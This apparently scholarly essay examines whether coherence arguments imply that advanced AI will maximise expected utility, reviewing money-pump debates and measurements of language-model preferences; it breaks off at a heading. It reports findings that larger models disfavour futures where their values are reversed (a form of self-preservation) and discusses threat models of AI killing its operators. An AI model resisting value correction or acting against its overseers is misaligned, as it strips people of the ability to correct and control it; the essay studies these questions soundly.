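Yudkowsky gave the fullest popular version of the argument in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In it, a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he buys a $1 million liver transplant that saves one child, but refuses to buy dialysis machines that each cost $100,000 and save three lives. If ten were available, the same $1 million would save thirty people. Robert stops wasting lives only when his choices fit a single price per life, so that he buys the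 options that cost less per life and refuses those that cost more. He needn't have this price in mind, and it may not fit his choices perfectly if some options are too large for his budget.

The essay treats probabilities in the same way. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Yudkowsky offers to take one apple from them and give back 0.8 of an apple if the coin lands heads, and 0.8 if it lands tails. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept it and are certain to lose 0.2 of an apple.

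Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't see an advanced AI defeating its own purposes should by default expect it to look as though it has probabilities and a utility function. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that a powerful AI might still look coherent to us because its remaining mistakes could be too subtle for humans to notice. He says in a note that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

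Robert's case is more relevant to AI than the coffee seller's, because any agent with a budget can waste part of it, and an agent that wastes less will achieve more. But Yudkowsky began by giving Robert one thing to maximise. It is harder to say whether an agent that cares about several things and has no settled way of weighing them against each other must also waste something.

### What the theorems assume

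The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem shows that an agent that avoids losses must maximise expected utility. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues accept his objection and build on it.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from the axioms, without any reference to losses. The same is true of a later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which also derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. Arguments like the one about the coin do involve sure losses, but they only constrain an agent's beliefs, and an agent with perfectly consistent beliefs may still have preferences that fit no utility function.

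The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that capable agents must maximise utility, and Yudkowsky's essay describes it as the real argument behind his examples. It concerns policies for choosing actions based on observations. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Under the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a chance above zero. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already transitive and complete, meaning that they can compare any two options. Thornley says that Omohundro's derivation also overlooks the completeness axiom.

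One reader answered Thornley by writing down a small theorem of the missing kind. Let p(X, Y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation X to situation Y. Suppose that no series of moves that returns to its starting point costs the agent money overall. Then if the agent would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand payment to move from Z back to X:

if p(X, Y) > 0 and p(Y, Z) > 0, then p(Z, X) < 0.

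Otherwise the three moves together would take money from the agent and bring it back to X.

This result does show that avoiding losses requires a kind of consistency. But it starts by assigning a number to every pair of situations, which assumes that the agent can compare them all. Thornley accepted the result and replied that it rules out only cycles. The reader agreed that avoiding losses doesn't by itself imply a utility function, though he thought Thornley was using the term "coherence theorem" too strictly. The important question is therefore whether an agent that refuses to compare some things must suffer losses as a result.

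### An egg, an album and a dollar

Someone who lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to either one. In Thornley's examples, a person choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, because adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer that pot. A person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not make them prefer it. If someone forces this second person to choose, their pick doesn't show that they value the two equally.

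Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar less in her purse, and B the album. She prefers A to A-minus, and has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. She starts with A, and a dealer offers her B in exchange. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept. The dealer then offers her A-minus in exchange for B. She doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so she may accept again. She now has her egg back and is a dollar poorer.

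Unlike the coffee drinker, she can refuse either trade without giving up anything she prefers. Thornley therefore suggests that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When she swaps the egg for the album, she turns down A. A-minus is worse than A, so she keeps the album, and the dealer gets nothing.

Thornley also argues that obeying the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose an agent can take X now, or wait and choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. If it waits, the rule forbids Y, so it must take Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, so waiting could only lead to something worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken X at the start.

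Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen later made the idea more formal. Agents with incomplete preferences who follow Petersen's rule for choosing over time are invulnerable to money pumps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences, only that an agent's preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the gaps can be filled in some consistent way.

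The egg's owner can be modelled as having two utility functions and preferring one option to another only when both rank it higher. One function might assign 10 to the egg, 9 to the egg less a dollar and 5 to the album, while the other assigns 10, 9 and 15. Both rank the egg above the egg less a dollar, but only the second ranks the album above the egg. Her preferences are still orderly, and she differs from a utility maximiser mainly in having no fixed rate at which she would trade one kind of value for another.

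Thornley's proof requires that her clear preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance what offers she will get, and that she can reason backwards. The rule can fail when something unexpected happens. Suppose she takes the album and a fire then ruins it. A neighbour offers her the egg in exchange for the ruined album and a dollar. She would much rather have the egg, but the rule forbids the trade because the egg less a dollar is worse than the egg she turned down. Any sensible agent would break the rule. An AI acting in a changing world would need a more flexible version that applied only to losses it could have foreseen.

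### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that he could easily supply the missing theorem. Whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object because it had no preference between them.

This money pump works against an agent that accepts every trade it doesn't mind. The egg's owner has a reason to object to the second trade, because she remembers what she gave up. A gap in her preferences also doesn't make her passive in general. Someone who can't rank an apple against a banana may still gladly swap the apple for a banana and ten thousand dollars.

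Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of something powerful that steers the future and doesn't choose like an expected utility maximiser, yet has no better strategy available by its own standards. He thought Thornley was in effect pointing to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that a rock doesn't have incomplete preferences, since we can describe it as indifferent between all options. Another reader proposed an agent that collects apples and bananas and follows Thornley's rule. It prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many of both fruits and more of one. The reader asked how an equally intelligent utility maximiser would gain an advantage over it.

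The fruit collector is a fair answer to the claim that such agents are impossible, but it is little evidence of how often they would arise. On that question the two sides are closer than their argument about theorems suggests. Another reader proposed that anyone trying to build the most powerful agent they can, without a precise understanding of minds, will probably get something very close to an expected utility maximiser. Thornley said this could well be right. He mainly wanted to oppose the claim that money pumps will force an agent that starts out powerful, with incomplete preferences, to become a utility maximiser later.

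The reader also said that an agent with one gap in its preferences hardly differs from a maximiser. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid losses. An agent that can't compare most of the outcomes people care about might behave very differently from one that can rank them all.

### Four offers for the egg

Gustafsson gives a more careful argument that incomplete preferences lead to losses. His pump depends on caution, and with the egg and the album it goes as follows. The owner has the egg, and the dealer announces four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

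1. She pays him one dollar to go away.
2. She pays him two dollars to go away.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and also pays a dollar.

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg without paying anything. The example assumes that she has a gap between the egg and the album, so she prefers neither, even if one of them comes with a loss of one or two dollars.

At the fourth offer she might choose either the egg or the album less a dollar, since she can't rank them. Refusing the third offer is therefore risky. She might end up with the album less a dollar when she could have had the album for free, and the only other possible result is the egg, which she doesn't prefer to the album. So she would cautiously accept the third offer. This means that at the second offer she would be choosing between the egg less two dollars and the album, and again she might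 choose either. Refusing the first offer is risky too, since she might then lose two dollars rather than one, and the only other possible result is the album, which she doesn't prefer to the egg less a dollar. So she accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for an egg she already had.

Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. It stops her from paying two dollars after she has refused to pay one, and from paying a dollar for the album after she has refused it for free. This removes the risks that made caution sensible, so she can safely refuse the first offer.

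Gustafsson considers a very similar policy, which is to follow one's plan unless one prefers not to. He accepts that this policy would defeat his pump if rationality required it, but he doesn't think rationality does. By the time she hears the fourth offer, the free album is gone. Its loss is a sunk cost, and he holds that what is rational to choose depends only on the options still open. If so, accepting the fourth offer would not be irrational. He also answers the objection that completeness is too demanding for a limited mind. An agent could work out its rankings as needed, just as a calculator works out sums instead of storing them all.

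His argument may succeed as an account of ideal rationality, but it doesn't support a forecast about AI. It requires only that an agent with gaps could break the rule without being irrational. To predict losses, we would need to know that the agent will break it. An AI that always follows the rule keeps its dollar, whether or not rationality requires it to follow the rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the same distinction between requirements of rationality and the behaviour of advanced AI. They also take the success of such rules as a reason to doubt that options an agent has given up are always irrelevant.

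Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on how often money pumps occur. He holds that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible case, however unlikely. He says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm. Anyone who wants to use his conclusion to predict what training will produce has to argue for that separately.

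### Why an agent might fill its gaps

There is a better reason to expect gaps to close, and it doesn't involve a dealer. Yudkowsky's essay supposes that Robert cares about children and old people separately. In one department, he moves money in a way that saves two more children and eight fewer old people. In another, he makes a trade that saves two more old people and one fewer child. If he makes the first trade once and the second twice, he saves no extra children and four fewer old people. Even if he has no idea how a child's life compares with an old person's, he shouldn't trade one for the other at such different rates in different places.

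Thornley's rule prevents this particular loss if Robert keeps all his decisions in view, because the final result is worse than the one he could have had by leaving the budget alone. But the rule doesn't prevent every kind of waste. Suppose a coin toss each month determines which of two proposals Robert receives. If it lands heads, he can save three more children and one fewer old person. If it lands tails, he can save three more old people and one fewer child. He has a preferential gap in both cases and refuses both proposals. He never picks anything worse than an option he turned down, so he obeys the rule. But if he accepted every proposal, he would save on average

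0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

more child each month, and by the same sum one more old person. By both of his standards, the plan of always accepting is better than the plan of always refusing.

An agent with gaps in its preferences therefore has a reason to decide in advance how it will handle such trades. Once Robert plans to accept them, he acts as though neither life were worth more than three times the other. An AI that made thousands of such decisions, in a world it understood well, might end up with fairly settled exchange rates between most of the things it cared about. Its basic preferences wouldn't have to change, since Robert's plan doesn't require him to choose anything he likes less.

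This seems a stronger argument than any money pump, because the gains are real and don't depend on anyone trying to exploit the agent. It still doesn't show that the agent's preferences must be complete. It assumes that Robert judges a plan by the average number of lives saved, and that he can foresee the kinds of trade he will face and group them together. Many different exchange rates would serve him equally well, and he may have no reason to settle a choice that comes up only once. Pressure to make consistent plans is also weaker than pressure to adopt one utility function for everything.

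### What coherence costs

Even when an inconsistency wastes resources, removing it may use up more. A company that loses $100 a year through muddled purchasing shouldn't spend $10,000 on consultants to fix it. On these grounds, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) rejects the inference from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise his view, behaving like a maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

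One drawback of satisfying the axioms is the computation it requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can work out in a reasonable time which choices would satisfy the axioms. The agent can either try to get roughly as much utility as possible and accept that its choices will sometimes conflict, or fit the axioms perfectly and give up on getting even roughly as much of what it originally wanted. An agent that cares about results may well prefer some inconsistency.

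An agent can also avoid exploitation without making its preferences coherent. The coffee drinker might stop dealing with the seller once she has lost three dollars. Her preferences would still be cyclic, but avoiding that one seller would be enough to protect her if few other people tried the same trick.

Some people argue that training will produce agents that maximise expected utility, even if the AI doesn't weigh the losses from failing to do so. On this view, agents that don't maximise expected utility suffer sure losses, and optimisation penalises those losses and so eliminates the agents. The philosopher Christian Tarsney describes this argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but is sceptical of it. He still assumes expected utility maximisation in his own analysis of power-seeking, though he calls this a substantive assumption.

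Training can only penalise losses that occur during training. A system that learns to trade against opponents who search for weaknesses will often meet money pumps and should lose its cyclic preferences quickly, while one that learns to translate documents may never meet any. The taxi passenger's kind of waste is more common, since a system that keeps undoing its own work will take longer and score worse. Training therefore puts pressure on a system to remove inconsistencies within the tasks it covers, but much less pressure to rank outcomes it never has to choose between. Even in markets, exploitation isn't certain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences depart from expected utility theory.

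### Which axioms a loss-avoiding agent needs

The pumps support some conditions on preferences much better than others.

| Condition | How far avoiding losses supports it | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | Strongly | The agent will pay something to satisfy any preference, can look ahead, and doesn't bind itself to earlier plans |
| Completeness | Weakly | The agent also disregards options it has turned down |
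| Transitivity in full | Partly | The agent's preferences are complete |
| Independence | Well for clear reversals, less well in full | Clear reversals need only the assumptions for cycles. The full axiom also needs completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | Less directly | The other three axioms hold, and it is a mistake to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance |

Transitivity requires more than an absence of cycles. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays a dollar to swap it for B, and pays another to swap B for A. It then accepts a dollar to swap A for C, which leaves it where it started but a dollar poorer. Agents that look ahead can avoid this simple money pump, but Gustafsson describes others that exploit them. If the agent has a preferential gap between A and C instead of being indifferent, his argument against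 it relies on completeness, and so depends on how the dispute about the egg is resolved.

Independence is more robust than Thornley suggested. He suspected that without completeness, the money-pump arguments for the other axioms fail too. A weaker form of independence survives, and it covers the Allais paradox, the best-known way in which people depart from expected utility. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is just the first one with a coin toss in front of it, since half of 90% is 45%. If u is the utility of each prize and winning nothing counts as 0, the first preference requires

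u($1 million) > 0.9 · u($5 million),

and the second requires the opposite.

In Yudkowsky's essay, someone with these preferences faces a switch that selects one of the two prizes. Before the toss, she pays a penny to set it to the 90% chance of $5 million. If the toss goes well, she pays another penny to set it back to the certain million. A person who looked ahead wouldn't pay the first penny, but Gustafsson's version exploits her too. She begins with the switch set to the $5 million gamble and knows that, if the toss goes well, somebody will offer her the certain million and she will accept. Before the toss, she prefers her current gamble to the one this later trade would give her. So she pays a penny to cancel the offer, when she could have kept her gamble for free by refusing it. This argument doesn't assume completeness, because it relies only on two preferences that she clearly has.

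The case for continuity is weaker. Gustafsson's example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. This person would pay a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, and the same sum to remove a risk a trillion times smaller. The payment will almost certainly have made no difference, but it might have prevented a death, so Gustafsson calls this only almost a money pump. An AI with a prohibition that it wouldn't trade against anything would violate continuity in the same way, and its makers might think the prohibition worth the occasional payment.

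AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that these arguments apply only to agents whose choices might thwart their own preferences, so some entities may face no pressure towards coherence at all. An agent under that pressure will tend to lose its cyclic preferences and Allais-style reversals, and it has some reason to settle how it trades off goods it often has to choose between, but it can leave many options unranked against each other.

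## Coherent over which outcomes?

The coffee drinker who paid three dollars to get her one-lump cup back looks foolish only if her last cup is the same outcome as her first. If she enjoys swapping cups, she got something for her money. Every money pump depends on a decision like this about which outcomes count as the same. Arbital describes coherence theorems as being about whether an agent's behaviour fits "some consistent global preference ordering", but that description doesn't specify what the agent is ordering. We therefore learn little from calling a mind "approximately coherent" unless we also specify the outcomes.

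### A utility function for twitching

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows how little coherence rules out if an outcome can be a whole history of the world. Take any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible history. For each history h and action a, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

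The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it does, and would score less by doing anything else. Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches left, right, left. It scores 3 over those three steps, and would have scored at most 2 by doing anything else. So the robot is a perfect expected utility maximiser, although its twitching isn't directed at any result. Nobody can exploit it either, because there is nothing it would mind losing. The same construction works for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

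The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still constrains choices between gambles when we count whole histories as outcomes. But if we only watch what an agent does, we can always say that it preferred the actual history to the alternatives.

People who fear utility maximisers usually imagine a utility function about something large, such as human happiness, where a small mistake could be catastrophic. Shah points out that a small mistake in a function like the robot's could be trivial. If its makers accidentally assign a 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe, the result may be a stubbed toe. He concludes that the danger comes from goal-directed behaviour, which he deliberately leaves to intuition to identify, and that no coherence theorem implies an agent must have goals. Omohundro's argument about AI drives doesn't derive goals either, since he defines an AI as a system that has goals and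 tries to accomplish them.

Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligence that only twitched. But that is a fact about AI developers, and it doesn't follow from a theorem about preferences. To infer goals from intelligence, we need a further premise about either what people will want to build or what training tends to produce.

Yudkowsky has such a premise, that hard tasks require a search for outcomes. In his 2021 discussion with Ngo, he used the same image for the opposite purpose, saying that a planner whose plans didn't favour any outcome would just lie on the ground "randomly twitching". He was right that such a planner would be useless. A developer who wants useful work will reject it for that reason, but coherence doesn't rule it out.

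### The same city twice

Ngo had taken up Shah's point two years earlier, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences between mutually exclusive outcomes at a single moment. Yudkowsky's prediction is about how agents behave over time, so it needs a different definition of coherence. Ngo tried one definition in which an outcome is the state of the world at one instant, and another in which it is everything that happens from the beginning of the universe to the end.

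Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, she has paid $150 to be where she started. If they are histories, she may like round trips, and by Shah's construction no behaviour could show her to be incoherent. Yudkowsky treats trips like this as incoherent, so his outcomes must be something closer to states.

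But some reasonable goals can't be defined over states of the world. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world could show whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. Ngo thinks almost everyone cares to some extent about how they act as well as the results.

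The traveller also may not have returned to the same state. She is a little older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. If these differences count, she never faces the same choice twice, and nothing she does can be inconsistent. We normally ignore such differences because we know roughly what people care about, but no theorem shows that an AI must ignore them too.

Ngo concluded that the prediction has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important, and that the standard arguments for coherence don't justify doing so. He proposed that we stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is more openly subjective. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but stood by the broad argument.

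His argument shows that coherent behaviour is undefined until somebody chooses the outcomes, not that every choice is arbitrary. Someone worried about an AI's effect on the electricity supply can reasonably ask whether its actions are coherent over states of the power grid, and ignore everything else. The answer may not hold for other outcomes.

### Two doors and two rooms

In *a simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), Wentworth fixed the outcomes in advance by making utility depend only on the state of the world at a final time. He proved that coherence then rules out some behaviour.

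Suppose a robot enters a building by the front or side door. From either door, its first step can take it into the left or right corridor. Its second step takes it to the room at the end, which is red for the left corridor and blue for the right. The robot always goes left from the front door and right from the side door.

If the red room has a utility of 10 and the blue room 6, we can work backwards. The left corridor is worth 10, because it leads to the red room, and the right corridor is worth 6. Each door is worth as much as the better of its two corridors, so

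V(front) = V(side) = max(10, 6) = 10.

From the front door the robot gets the full 10, but from the side door it gets only 6. If we swap the utilities, it loses 4 at the front door instead.

| Utility of red and blue | Result from the front door | Result from the side door | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 and 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The policy is optimal for a utility function over the final rooms only if both rooms have the same utility, in which case it doesn't matter what the robot does.

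In a larger building, one inconsistency doesn't imply complete indifference. If there is also a green room and the robot always goes there when it can, its choices fit utilities of 6 for red, 6 for blue and 10 for green. According to the theorem, complete indifference is the only fit for a policy exactly when its inconsistent choices connect all the final states, for example by linking red with blue and blue with green.

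Wentworth's simplest example is an agent that could move to any state at any time but always stays where it is. Since it would stay in any state, it can't prefer any state to another. An AI that always left the world as it found it would fail this test, but it might be doing exactly what its operators want.

The theorem involves no trades and no dealer, so it avoids the objection that few people will try to run money pumps on an AI. It also gives "approximately coherent" an exact meaning. If the robot's result is always within ε of the best possible, the utilities of the red and blue rooms can differ by at most ε.

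All of this depends on the strong assumptions that the robot sees the complete state of the building and that each action has only one possible result. Wentworth says that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". Real agents are almost always uncertain in this way.

The theorem also assigns no utility to anything before the end. Suppose we add 5 whenever the robot goes left from the front door or right from the side door. With red at 10 and blue at 6, its usual choice at the side door now scores 6 + 5 = 11, compared with 10 for going left, so its policy becomes optimal. With enough freedom to reward intermediate steps, we can make any policy optimal, as in Shah's construction.

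Different routes must also lead to the same final state. A reader of *a simple toy coherence theorem* pointed out that if the final state includes a record of which door the robot used, there are four final states. We can then give a utility of 10 to "red by the front door" and "blue by the side door" and 6 to the other two, which makes the robot perfectly coherent.

Another reader considered whether this trick works in the real world. If the laws of physics allow the present to be reconstructed from the future, then a wish never to use one's little finger could in principle be written as an extremely long condition on the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. The reader dismissed this as a technicality because different paths can lead to futures that no one could tell apart by measurement.

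Wentworth takes the theorem to show that coherence is a non-trivial requirement for outcomes far from the agent in time or space. He compares this to electric fields. We can produce any field by arranging charges, but only certain fields are possible in empty space away from the charges. Similarly, any behaviour makes sense if the agent can care about the behaviour itself, but far fewer policies make sense as ways of controlling something distant. In the comments he argued that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over distant things.

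One commenter thought it too big a leap from an AI that has preferences about a resource and makes long-term plans to one that relentlessly maximises that resource. Many rankings of outcomes would look harmless to us. Another suggested saying directly that systems with preferences about the distant future are scary, and then discussing whether people are likely to build them. This is a better starting point, because the theorem assumes the agent is trying to affect a distant outcome and doesn't predict that a capable AI will try to.

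### A pressure that may be weak

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but thinks coherence arguments still have more force than people assume. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it can make some behaviours more likely than others. Behaviour that looks coherent to an observer may also come from a mind whose actual preferences conflict.

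Grace gives the example of an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off in exchange for evening-only access. It now pays $6 a week for a membership that doesn't let its owner attend the classes. If the bot wants a good membership and wants to save money, but weighed the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. It therefore has a reason to change, even if an observer could fit its choices to a strange utility function on which it wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

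She compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying a chat. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. We would expect the second car to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. The agent may correct its own preferences, the designers or the training process may favour more coherent agents, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She expects the result to resemble the original agent with less conflict. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is unlikely to start twitching or to develop a taste for one particular sequence of purchases. Since it wastes less, it will pursue its original aims more effectively. Grace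 compares an incoherent agent to a company that keeps rotating between three chief executives, each of whom undoes the others' work.

This is a plausible account of how a mind that already has goals could become more goal-directed, and it doesn't need a theorem. But the effect of the pressure depends on whether the agent can change itself. In a summary two weeks later, AI Impacts listed what an agent would need to do this. It must detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make the problem a priority, treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its preferences. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Humans, for example, still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years.

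The pressure also does not change preferences that are strange but consistent. Grace imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. These preferences do not conflict with each other. If the creature were an AI, its owner might still want to change it. He might refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, then find that the AI had bought him one for $15 because it was Tuesday. For a commercial AI, this pressure from its owner may matter more than any changes the AI makes to itself, and it favours the outcomes the owner notices and pays for.

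Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target, which was the step from being intelligent to having any goals. He thought it questionable at best that GPT-3 cared about anything, and plausible that a superintelligent expert system wouldn't. He agreed that an agent that weakly has goals has a reason to pursue them more consistently, though he didn't know how strong this effect was. Grace said they agreed, if she now understood him. She pictured a scale of goal-directedness with a force pulling agents up it, but probably no force at the very bottom.

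Another reader thought that even this agreement assumed too much, because nobody had explained what it means for a real mind to be an expected utility maximiser. He compared utility to the health points of a computer game character, who dies when they reach zero. Somebody could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die from enough damage, but a surgeon couldn't learn from this how a liver works. A defender answered that a sound theory of health points could still help doctors decide whom to treat first. The critic agreed, but said he wouldn't use health points to design an artificial liver. The comparison is apt because a utility function may help us predict what an AI will do without helping its designers work out which part of it to change.

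### A scientist who looks for aliens

In 2026 a critic went further than Shah and denied that a superintelligence would even approximate a rational agent with coherent preferences. The critic argued that a superintelligence must be able to make discoveries, so it must pursue research without knowing where it will lead. The critic gave the example of a scientist whose search for alien life might end in an invasion, a peaceful first meeting, or only a Nobel prize. She ranks these outcomes very differently, so the search itself has no fixed place in her ranking.

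The critic denied that this is an ordinary gamble, because at the frontier of knowledge the scientist has no grounds for assigning probabilities and may not even know what the possibilities are. Yet she isn't defeating her own purposes, because she values the search itself.

The best reply came from a reader who objected that a preference ordering should rank states of the world, whatever data the agent uses to estimate them. The scientist can consistently rank a peaceful meeting above an invasion even when she is unsure which she will get. Expected utility theory is designed for choices whose results are uncertain. The critic answered that minds can rank only their representations of the world. But those representations can be mistaken without making the ranking inconsistent.

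If the scientist can't assign any probabilities, she may be unable to compare searching with staying at home. That would be a gap in her preferences of the kind Thornley defends, and it would violate the completeness axiom without making her choices contradictory. If she values searching for its own sake, we can describe her with a utility function that gives weight to searching, so her choices are coherent over her actions even if they aren't coherent over the outcomes.

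### Breadth, time and degree

A chess engine's coherence is limited to the game. Chess meets several of the conditions in Wentworth's theorem, because the engine sees the whole board, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and only the result counts. A strong engine's moves work together very well to win. But the engine has no preference between a world with a thousand chess clubs and one with none, so it has no reason to bring about either.

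An agent's domain of coherence is the set of outcomes and situations over which its choices fit one utility function. Domains can differ independently in the subjects they cover, in how long the agent keeps the same aims, and in how closely its choices fit the function. Ngo's imagined AI scientist reasons about many things but forgets its purpose after a few days. People pursue some aims for decades, but no single utility function fits their choices well.

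| | Subjects covered | Length of time | Closeness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Positions on a board | One game | Very close |
| Ngo's forgetful scientist | Experiments and what they reveal | Hours or days | Possibly close |
| Human being | Almost anything | Up to decades | Loose |
| The AI that Yudkowsky fears | People, machines and resources beyond its task | As long as its plan takes | Close enough for the plan to work |

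Yudkowsky's argument depends most on the AI having preferences over a broad range of outcomes, since an AI that cared only about molecular designs would have no preference about whether its operators lived. In 2021 he described a possible intermediate case, a system that reasons about the effects of its actions in only one domain, which its makers programmed in advance, using a separable part of its mind. Whether anyone could make such a system do enough useful work is a design question.

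His argument also requires the AI to keep its aims long enough to carry out its plan. How long that is depends on the plan and on whether the AI can leave itself notes. An AI that could kill its operators within an afternoon would need to keep its aims only for that afternoon.

The argument is least strict about how closely an AI's choices must fit a utility function. An AI could fall for the Allais paradox, or waste a tenth of its resources through muddled priorities, and still outwit much less capable people. Occasional contradictions in an AI's choices are therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, unless they are bad enough to ruin long plans.

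No coherence theorem shows that an agent must have preferences over a broad range of outcomes. Yudkowsky argues for this breadth by claiming that skills generalise, but an agent's skills can cover subjects that its preferences don't. For example, an AI may be able to predict exactly how its operators would react to a lie without preferring any of their reactions. A system that melted the world's GPUs would have to keep pursuing an outcome in the open world until it finished, but the theorems don't settle whether it would also have preferences about the people who might switch it off.

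## Do more capable models make more consistent choices?

Researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models' preferences are, over a much wider range of outcomes than chess offers. They ask a model thousands of questions about which of two outcomes it would prefer, find the utility function that best fits the answers, and count the answers that don't fit. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that large networks able to solve many novel problems would come to plan with something like utilities. This method tests his prediction only indirectly, because it measures answers to questions rather than plans. But it can show whether a model's judgements about the world are consistent with each other, and whether more capable models are more consistent.

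### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only a selection, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility.

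A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utility of x is 1 higher than that of y and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of the answers and checked how well they predicted the rest.

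The predictions improved steadily with model size. Models that scored higher on the multiple-choice exam MMLU also chose more decisively and had fewer cyclic preferences. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility they assigned to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities they assigned to each possible candidate winning.

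Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also recover much of the ranking by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, especially for larger models. So the models carry information about the ranking internally, although a network can contain information without using it to plan.

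Reassuringly, larger models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. But they also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which Mazeika and colleagues count as a decline in corrigibility. The researchers add that this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

One of their findings counts against coherence over time. Larger models discounted future money hyperbolically, as people tend to do. Suppose a model values money n months away at 1/(1 + n) of its amount. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which it values at $750. But it prefers $1,500 in thirteen months (worth about $107 to it now) to $1,000 in twelve (about $77). A year later, if it still discounts this way, it will want to switch to the $1,000. The researchers always offered $1,000 immediately as one option, so they did not observe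 such reversals, but the curve they fitted implies them.

### Wording, order and forced choice

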